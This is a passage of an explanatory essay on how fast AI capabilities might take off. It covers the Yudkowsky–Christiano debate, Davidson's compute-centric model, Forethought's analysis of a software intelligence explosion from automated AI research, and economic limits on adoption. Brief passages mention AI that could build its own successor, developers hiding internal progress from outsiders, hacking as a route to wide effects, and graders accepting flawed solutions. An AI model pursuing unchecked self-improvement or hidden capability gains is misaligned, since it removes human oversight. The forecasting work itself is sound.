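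A leader can stay ahead even when everyone knows the direction of progress. Yudkowsky cited the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and Intel before it. Christiano offered an example that counted against his own view that competition would erode Nvidia's high markup on AI chips. He had moved most of his Nvidia money into other semiconductor companies, and over the following year their shares rose 50 percent while Nvidia's rose 70 percent. One year of share prices proves little, but competitors evidently need time to catch up.

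Language models have since developed more as Christiano expected. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all trained broadly similar systems, so the field looks more like chipmaking than like the Wright brothers' workshop. Yudkowsky had allowed for this possibility, though he thought it less likely and expected it to end in disaster anyway. But somebody could still find a better method outside the field of language models.

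A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* argues that even a completely new method would take a reasonable time to pass through the range of human ability. The method would probably work first on an enormous computing cluster. The commenter thinks somebody would use such a cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. This makes a sudden breakthrough by a lone inventor less likely, but a large company with a secret method could still surprise everyone else.

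Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view and expect bigger jumps if the world had spent only $100 billion on AI research in its entire history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people go a long time without using AI to speed up AI research, because they can't or won't, and then start.

### Smooth curves and hindsight

According to Christiano, most technologies that people work hard to improve get better continuously on the measures those people care about. The first version of a new thing is usually almost useless. He thinks someone normally builds that version "somewhat before" it would be a very big deal, and it then becomes a bigger deal as people improve it.

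Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI's progress at Go was gradual. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength even though it contained only a little innovation relative to earlier AI. Christiano wanted to plot Elo ratings, which measure players' strength from their results, against time or research spending. He guessed that AlphaGo's rise would look normal after adjusting for the move from a single programmer to a large team. Neither of them had plotted the ratings, and Christiano admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail.

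Yudkowsky complains that people can always find a smooth curve afterwards. A historian who is free to choose the measure, starting date and group of researchers will find continuity almost anywhere. For example, one can cite the first AlphaFold as a precursor to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, even though only the second version let researchers start replacing other methods.

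One remedy is to choose the measure beforehand. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of money. Yudkowsky thought the figures on computing power would be "cool" to have but not obviously relevant to anything important. His worry is reasonable, because the cost of recognising faces in photographs could fall steadily for ten years without helping us predict when AI will be able to run a chemistry laboratory.

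He also suggested that the decisive technology might not make much difference on the tasks researchers already test, but improve much faster on some that few people are watching. If so, every popular graph could stay smooth until very late. Christiano therefore has to assume that the smooth measures are also the ones that matter. The history of other technologies can make that assumption plausible for general intelligence but can't establish it.

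### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is human evolution. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. A fairly small biological change gave humans the ability to build nuclear plants. If a small change in intelligence could have such a large effect once, the same might happen with AI.

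Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for being useful, and that a creature can change very quickly in traits that aren't being selected for. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him as saying that evolution "really is optimizing something quite different" from human domination of the world. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems. If general reasoning helps, they will put a weak form of it into their products as early as they can, even if that makes the products slower or more expensive.

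He adds that there is a limit to how much the comparison can prove. Suppose that, before looking at any apes, we give his explanation one chance in four: even if intelligence improves smoothly when someone is aiming for it, evolution's different aim would produce a leap like this one. Smooth improvement then predicts the leap with a probability of at least 1/4. The rival theory can't predict it with a probability above 1, so the leap favours the rival by at most 4 to 1. In general:

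greatest possible shift in the odds = 1 ÷ prior probability of the explanation

The limit depends on that prior probability. If the prior is one in fifty, the limit is 50 to 1, which gives Christiano little protection. Yudkowsky says a high prior is often unwarranted for theories that explain away the few awkward facts we have.

His main reply applies whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if so many new abilities arrived together, some small change in design must bring many abilities at once. AI developers could come across such a change. He finds it very plausible that the first truly general AI will be weaker than a human, but he sees no reason why it should take years to become dangerous after its developer gives it a hundred times as much computing power.

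*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* questions whether AI could repeat the human leap. Human progress sped up enormously when people began to accumulate culture, because each generation could build on what earlier ones had learned. Developers train every new AI model from scratch, so the equivalent for AI would be learning to reuse the computation that went into earlier models. That would help only a little, because each leading model uses many times more computation than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, then all of a model's predecessors together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11 percent of its own total.

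This removes one possible cause of a leap, but not the small change in design that Yudkowsky describes. So the comparison with chimpanzees shows that such a change is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that developers who test every version for usefulness would go from almost nothing to human level in one step.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Christiano gives reasons for expecting continuity but no detailed mechanism. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy has one, and it starts from the computation that goes into training. Better algorithms do the same work with fewer calculations, so he combines hardware and software in a single quantity:

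effective compute = software efficiency × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

If software becomes twice as efficient, chips perform twice as many calculations per dollar, and a developer spends three times as much, effective compute rises twelvefold.

In Davidson's model, the effective compute in the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. His best guess is that training AI to perform all of them would take 10³⁶ calculations with 2020 algorithms, which is 10,000 times more than the 10³² needed for AI that can perform 20 percent. He is very unsure of this ratio and thinks it could be anywhere from about ten to about 100 million.

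As AI takes over tasks, it speeds up the growth of all three factors. If AI performs a share x of tasks and keeps pace with the people doing the rest, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Davidson's best guess is that very many copies of the AI could raise output by up to the cube of this factor. He limits it to the cube because the tasks that people still do hold back the total.

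| Share of tasks AI performs | Output with AI keeping pace | Output with unlimited AI on its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | about 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same reasoning applies to research on chips and algorithms. More research improves both, and a larger economy has more money for training, so the next training run is bigger. The resulting AI can perform more tasks, and the process repeats. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks, meaning that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them. Spending then grows much faster.

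In a simplified version of the calculation, human investment alone would raise effective compute about threefold a year, enough to close a 10,000-fold gap in eight years. In the full model, which has more bottlenecks, closing the gap takes about 12 years. When AI helps with the research, this falls to about five. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. The median takeoff, from AI that can do 20 percent of tasks to AI that can do all of them, was about three years.

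He doesn't rely entirely on the simulations. In his own probabilities, he allows for sudden jumps, which shorten some takeoffs, and for delays that the model leaves out, which lengthen others.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
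| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The estimate of "about three years" is the middle of a very wide range, and it is sensitive to how hard AGI is to build. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ calculations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. He assumes that AGI can be built with enough computation alone, which leaves out the work of gathering data and building practice environments. He also assumes no delay between developing an AI and using it.

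Davidson's model assumes that abilities rise continuously with effective compute, and this is the assumption that matters most for the dispute with Yudkowsky. Because of it, the model can show how a gradual takeoff might go but can't provide evidence that takeoff will be gradual. Davidson finds the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing, and assigns about a 6 percent probability to a jump equivalent to more than ten years of earlier progress.

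The simulations can also be compared with Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years. Two years before, it is 2.4 years, and one year before, it is 0.7 years. Rough interpolation suggests that output would grow a little less than twofold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which puts the typical result very close to the boundary, on the fast side. The comparison is rough because delays in using AI would make output growth slower and later, but it shows that a continuous takeoff isn't necessarily a slow one.

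### How a continuous curve can be steep

Davidson agrees with Christiano that takeoff will probably be continuous, but adds that it may still be very fast. The time it takes is the distance between the two levels of ability divided by the speed of progress. If both are in powers of ten, then:

years of takeoff = log₁₀(ratio of effective compute) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and possibly a hundredfold. These rates would produce very different takeoffs, but neither involves a sudden jump.

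| Yearly growth in effective compute | 10 times more needed | 10,000 times more needed | 100 million times more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100 times | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years |

At the top right, firms have more than a decade to use the intermediate systems. At the bottom left, those systems still exist, but few firms could reorganise their work around one before the next arrived, so takeoff would be continuous but not slow. Davidson gives about a 15 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if there are no discontinuities.

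The comparison between humans and chimpanzees can support a steep but continuous rise in capabilities as well as a jump. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains. A model three times as large, with a matching increase in data, needs about ten times as much computation to train. If chimpanzees could not do 20 percent of our tasks even after being selected for that ability, going from 20 percent of tasks to all of them might take no more than this tenfold increase. The rise would be continuous, but a developer could complete it in one or two training runs.

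Partial automation is also awkward because the tasks in most jobs depend on one another, and firms arrange the work for one person who knows the whole context. An accounts department might need years to reorganise itself so that AI could do a fifth of the work. If progress is quick, AI that can do the whole job arrives first, and the department skips partial automation.

AI's abilities are very uneven. It does best where there is plenty of data, where memory helps and where someone can easily check the answer. It could therefore become able to do 20 percent of tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson notes that we may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, without coming close to building machines that can do everything. He gives about a 40 percent chance that takeoff lasts more than five years.

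Uneven ability also weakens the argument from brain size, which treats intelligence as a single quantity. Language models that can write working programs but fail at simple office tasks don't fit on such a scale. The longer distances in the table therefore seem more likely than the shortest one, though nobody has measured the distance directly.

### The record since 2018

In 2021 Christiano predicted that there would be bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and that they would speed up coding a great deal before AI transformed the world. He thought Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, was still not useful, and he offered its future revenue as a test. By 2026, after many intermediate releases, programmers were using much better assistants at work, such as Claude Code. On the whole, this looks like the gradual progress he described.

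Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex-like technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. The outcome therefore fits his view as well, but only because his view ruled out so little. Christiano made the bolder prediction and deserves more credit. If one forecaster gives an outcome an 80 percent chance and another gives it 40 percent, and it happens, the odds in favor of the first forecaster's view double, which is some evidence for it but far from decisive.

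More years of steady progress by human researchers can't settle the main question, because they would also be consistent with Yudkowsky's view. He said in the debate that his more confident claims concern "what happens after it starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere", once AI is past the turbulent early stage. He expected the economy to stay roughly on trend until then, and said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in 2031 but not yet AGI.

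Still, Yudkowsky and Christiano were also arguing about the past. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as signs that the world is jumpier than gradualists think. If jumps before research is automated count as evidence for his view, then smooth progress during that period has to count as evidence against it. Christiano similarly complained that the years before AGI can't count as a success for a theory that makes no different predictions about them.

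Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one difference that people could observe in time. Christiano expects AI to take over AI research gradually, with the pace of the whole field doubling while people are still involved, then doubling again in less time. When he spoke of AI doing all of the research, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. So the most informative evidence will come from inside the laboratories, as AI systems take over more of the research and either speed it up gradually or suddenly do far more than earlier versions.

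## Could AI that does AI research end the gradual course?

A better AI model can do more of the work in most jobs, but in AI research it also helps build its successor, which can then do more of the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI that does AI research might not end the gradual course. Ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken more and more research. Automated researchers increase the amount of research done, but each further improvement also requires more research, so progress speeds up only if the amount done grows faster than the amount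 required.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Software here means everything except the hardware, including model design, training methods, data and scaffolding. If software progress alone kept accelerating, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Each improvement could be small and ordinary, but they would arrive closer and closer together, so the explosion wouldn't need a sudden jump of the kind Yudkowsky describes.

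Automated research could be very plentiful, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. The chips used to train a frontier model can then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Forethought expects this number to reach many millions within a few years. However, the first systems that can do all AI research may need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until efficiency improved. As a rough guess, full automation could cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

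### Doublings of software and doublings of effort

Forethought illustrates the two forces with a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling, because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last.

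Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and each later one takes 75 percent as long as the one before.

A single number, r, captures the difference:

r = doublings of software ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

Cumulative effort is all the research done so far. Software has doubled when AI can do twice as much useful work on the same chips, whether because it needs less computing power to run or because it is more able. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as good. r is about 0.63 in the example that slows down and about 1.7 in the one that speeds up.

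The threshold is at r = 1. For software to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Meanwhile the research workforce has doubled, because it grows in proportion to software. If twice as many researchers also get twice as much done in a month, then:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/r)

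Doublings get shorter when r is above 1, because the ratio is then below 1, and longer when r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First five doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 98 days | 296 days |
| 1 | equally long | 30 days | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 days | 121 days |
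| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 5 days | 73 days |

Even at r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times as good in under ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this to a year of recent progress from software, chips and spending combined, though it would happen when AI could already do all the research. So a feedback loop that eventually slows down could still be fast at first.

At r = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 275 days. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall, and it reaches zero when a fixed set of chips is doing as much as physics allows. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to be just above human level, since people are only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. The first fully automated researchers will also probably need far more computation to train than a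 human brain uses while growing up, which leaves room for improvement.

### Estimates from the history of software

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. For example, the typical computer algorithm has improved by about 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. This gives an r of about 4. Forethought puts little weight on that figure and more on estimates by the research group Epoch AI for particular fields.

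| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to leading AI systems, and its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate concerns the cost of training a model, but the size of the automated workforce depends on the cost of running one. It also counts researchers without accounting for their skill.

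Forethought then raises its estimate of r for two reasons. Better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. This gives a best guess for r of between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. Without them, the most relevant estimate doesn't rule out a loop that fades out.

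A more serious difficulty is that all this progress took place while computing power was growing. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the growing supply of chips may explain much of the progress. Researchers may also have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale, and those would run out sooner if the scale stopped increasing.

Forethought answers that experiments need less computation as software becomes more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Automated researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment began and stop it as soon as the result was clear, or they could work on prompts and scaffolds, which need little computation to test. Still, these workarounds may be slower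 than having more chips, and Forethought lowers its best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, and about 70% as long if r is 2.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how fixed computing power could stop progress. Call the quality of the algorithms A and the amount of training computation T, and suppose that:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

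Better algorithms help until A equals T, then stop helping until the developer gets more chips. The formula is deliberately extreme, but they cite strong evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, estimates of r from a period when computation was growing may be too high for a period when it stays fixed.

Long training runs are another obstacle. The main part of training can occupy a large data centre for months, and researchers can't learn from a model that hasn't finished training, however many or clever they are. But developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take 20 days and still have the equivalent of ten times the computation. Forethought expects long runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as runs keep getting shorter. It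 concludes that an explosion is at least fairly likely if AI automates all AI research and people don't intervene, but that nobody can be confident either way.

An explosion could also be short. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put about a 60 percent chance on software improvements alone compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance on compressing more than ten years into less than one. They cite an estimate that a very large explosion, with a million-fold improvement in software, could turn 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

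### The strength of the loop in 2026

Forethought starts from full automation of AI research, which hasn't happened. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

Their calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which have each been roughly tripling every year, so doubling efficiency takes about twice the effort. Doubling efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make research at least twice as productive, or about 15 percent more productive per point, continuously compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's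 research about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The evidence suggests a smaller gain than a self-sustaining loop requires. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive between the two models, as staff reported in a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, productivity rose about 9 percent per point. That is a little under 60 percent of the required rate, which would have raised productivity nearly twelvefold.

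Even 9 percent is probably too high for the period as a whole, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and faster staff don't speed up experiments that are waiting for chips. But 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, for example, the average would still be 9 percent, but the latest gains would be about 17 percent a point, enough to pass the threshold. A loop could therefore become self-sustaining some time before long-run averages showed it.

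It could also pass the threshold and fall back. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them well. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while, then be limited by the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little computation, such as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model, where each test takes a lot of computation.

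### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Forethought's r combines two kinds of progress. One lets the same chips run more automated researchers, and the other lets those researchers do things they couldn't do before. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the first can't replace the second. Standard models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and similarly doubts that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

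He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work a given amount of computation gets done on those tasks. By this definition, doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency. Two limits then apply, whatever else happens:

research output ≤ human researchers + automated researchers

research output ≤ human researchers ÷ (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^2.56

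In the first limit, automated researchers are counted by the number of people whose work they can do. If a laboratory employs 1,000 people and its chips can supply the work of another 4,000, it can do at most five times as much research as its people would alone, however many tasks AI has learned. In the second, the exponent depends on how easily more of one research task can make up for less of another. Tadepalli's baseline assumption gives an exponent of 2.56. With that exponent, if AI can do half the tasks, research can't exceed about six times the human level, even if AI costs nothing to run, because people still have to do the other half.

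An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to keep ahead of the rising difficulty of research. Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each, and both values have to exceed 1. For efficiency, he compares how quickly AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance with how quickly research staff has grown. The result is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses estimates of time horizons from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of lengths among METR's tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the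 work that only humans could still do. After attributing a little under half of the growth to software, he gets 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

This calculation assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. That seems doubtful for tasks that are short but hard to judge, such as choosing between two promising ideas, so the high figure for capability is less reliable than it looks.

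Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges that the evidence allows, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose and on data from different periods. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of cases. On his central estimates, lowering the return on efficiency by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion.

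Tadepalli's results, which may look more favourable to an explosion, answer a different question from those of Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been with AI at its recent level. Tadepalli asks where the loop would end up if past trends continued and AI took over a growing share of the tasks. The loop can be too weak to sustain itself today and still become self-sustaining later. Tadepalli leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle, and the possibility that AI develops better research judgement than any human, which could make an explosion more likely.

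### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research is done by AI. Tadepalli describes how the company divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how it rated particular tasks.

Even with a reliable total, we couldn't directly infer how much faster research would go. If AI did 25 percent of the tasks entirely alone and at no cost, research could be at most about 2.1 times as productive under Tadepalli's second limit. At 75 percent, the limit would be about 35 times. Under this formula, automation could therefore have a small effect at first and a very large one later, even if the share of tasks done by AI never jumped.

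Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic comparison of research judgement, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, against 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. They report that recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging. Researchers spend much of their time finding out why something doesn't work, so this weakness could slow the rest of the research.

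Surveys outside Anthropic give lower figures for productivity. Technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. An earlier METR study measured the work of experienced programmers and found that AI tools slowed them down in early 2025. The tools have improved since, but the study is a good reason not to rely on people's estimates of their own speed.

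OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. But the figure measures computation used rather than research produced, and the share may have started out tiny.

None of this shows how much sooner the next model arrives. To find that out, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The most useful experiment would be to give some research teams a better model and others an older one, then compare their progress.

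Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8 percent. An AI system could become able to build its successor without tripling that growth if limited chips or the difficulty of finding new ideas slowed progress.

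### Skill at research and skill at everything else

The loop can run on AI that is good at AI research but not at other work, such as running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into research, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. An explosion in narrow capabilities could produce major advances in mathematics and very efficient code while most offices changed slowly.

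In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this gap would last because AI gets good at what it can practise, and AI in an isolated data centre has little to practise on except code and tests. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but negotiators mostly leave descriptions of negotiations. Learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games, and an AI that learned more from each example would still lack examples of the negotiations themselves.

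Simulations may not fill the gap, because their designers have to know what counts as success. Reed notes that even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. In business, some information doesn't exist until people make choices. An AI confined to a data centre can't find out whether customers will want a new kind of insurance if they have never had to decide. Reed concludes that broad superintelligence will need long and expensive use in the real world, much as Narayanan argued that AI has to learn inside real organisations.

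One reply is that people learn unfamiliar jobs as they go, without thousands of examples. Automated researchers might discover how to make AI do the same, and then it would need only a short time in each new workplace. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test them on. But a large laboratory has managers, accounts, contracts and security staff, as well as records of how customers use its models. These may be enough to test a general learning method, even if AI couldn't learn every profession from them.

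Reed's argument is also weaker for tasks that a computer can check. An AI can practise breaking into copies of real software without having any customers, and it can tell immediately when it has succeeded. A narrow explosion could therefore have wide effects through hacking long before AI became good at jobs such as selling insurance.

### When model improvement outruns use

For years, AI models have improved while their use has spread, but that overlap may not continue. So far, the speed of improvement has depended largely on human researchers, and customers have had months or years to use each generation of models. If it came to depend on automated researchers, models could improve much faster, while customers would still need as long as before to adopt them.

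Suppose an insurer takes a year to approve and install a new model. If software doubles every six months, the model is a factor of four behind the best software when it goes into service. If software doubles every month, it is a factor of about 4,000 behind. Even if r is 0.7 and progress is slowing, the gap after a year is more than 32-fold. The insurer would be in an era of application, still getting useful work out of a model that the developer considered long out of date. The developer would be back in an era of iteration, with much faster improvement than before.

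How far AI improvement can separate from deployment depends partly on money. Cunningham and colleagues also include the loop in which revenue pays for the next models, and add its strength to that of the software loop. On their rough figures for 2026, the software loop has a little under 60 percent of the strength needed for acceleration, so sales and investment would have to provide the rest. That acceleration would still depend on customers, and it would be slower because data centres take time to build. A developer could keep accelerating without selling more or buying more chips only if the software loop passed the threshold alone. Developers would probably keep buying chips even then, which makes some kind of acceleration more likely than calculations with fixed hardware suggest.

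People could also slow the loop down deliberately. Forethought suggests that they might demand restrictions whenever progress felt too fast and lift them whenever it felt too slow, as many governments did with lockdowns during the pandemic. Growth might then stay close to r = 1 for a long time, although nothing in the technology would keep it there. Governments could see infections rising, but if a developer keeps its best systems for its own research, people outside the company may not know how fast AI is progressing.

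## Why might the economy absorb AI slowly even if models improve fast?

Even if developers released every model the day they finished it, everyone else would still need time to put it to use. Some economists expect AI to make output only about 4 percent higher by 2040, while the heads of AI companies expect large effects within decades or even years, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Several economists who expect slow effects accept that models will improve very quickly but doubt that workplaces, laws and habits will keep up.

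### Electric motors and factory floors

In a steam-powered factory, the engine drove the machines through belts. Electric motors wasted less energy in all but the simplest factories, so an owner could gain something by replacing the belts and changing nothing else. Motors also let owners put machines wherever best suited the work. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, count the resulting factory designs as a separate innovation that electricity made possible. Owners had to work out these designs and then rebuild their factories, which is one reason the productivity gains took decades.

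A law firm that gives each lawyer an AI assistant and changes nothing else saves some drafting time, much as the factory saved energy. To gain more, even with a better model, the firm has to decide which drafts a partner still needs to read, what junior lawyers should do all day, and how to charge by the hour for work that now takes minutes.

Such changes cost money before they bring any in, and official statistics can leave out what the money buys. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the procedures they are developing. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production and the 100 workers make 120 units a day. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point,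 though the firm is only 20 percent more productive than when it started.

Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. It makes early figures hard to interpret, because productivity can fall both at firms that invest wisely in AI and at firms that waste their money on it.

Baily and colleagues also ask how long the gains from AI would last. The light bulb made workers more productive, but once every workplace had bulbs, growth returned to its earlier rate. The dynamo kept growth higher for longer because it led to many further inventions. The microscope made research more efficient. They find that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, which is encouraging for long-run productivity. They still expect the gains to come slowly, as they did with earlier technologies of this kind.

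Rapid improvement can even delay the reorganisation. A firm that spends two years redesigning its work around this year's model may find that a later model makes half of the redesign unnecessary, so some managers will sensibly wait.

### Skills that come with practice

Some systems improve only through experience in the field, as Waymo's driverless cars showed. Patel's video editors similarly spend months learning what he and his audience like. For years he has tried to build AI tools for simpler jobs that only involve reading and writing text, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models do this work about 70% as well as he would like, but he can't coach them as he would an employee, so he still hires people.

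Amodei answered that coding agents manage without this kind of learning. A new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code and starts work. Models can take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what programmers need to know is already in the code, and most jobs have no such record.

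Amodei thinks existing methods could bring in trillions of dollars of revenue even if models never learn on the job as people do. He also sees a good chance that developers will give models this ability within a year or two. If they do, this cause of delay will largely disappear, but the law firm would still have to reorganise itself.

### Permission and competition

Large companies adopt AI coding tools many months later than start-ups do. The model's ability can't explain the delay, because both are buying the same model. Amodei describes large-company executives who must first convince themselves that a tool is worth, say, $50 million, then explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Staff may also have to change security permissions or rewrite an old program that checks code before release.

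Liability can take a long time to settle. A hospital that lets AI read scans needs to know whether the hospital, the software company or the supervising doctor will pay if the system misses a tumour. Until a court ruling, insurance policy or contract settles this, the hospital has good reason to keep a doctor reading every scan, in which case the AI saves little time.

Regulation can limit AI's benefits even when everyone wants to use it. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen imagines that AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs. Patients would still get new drugs only as fast as the US Food and Drug Administration approved them. Amodei says manufacturing and delivery can cause delays too, and that it took about a year and a half to get COVID-19 vaccines to everyone. The world has had a polio vaccine since the 1950s and still hasn't eradicated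 the disease, though he expects most uses of AI to spread more easily than that.

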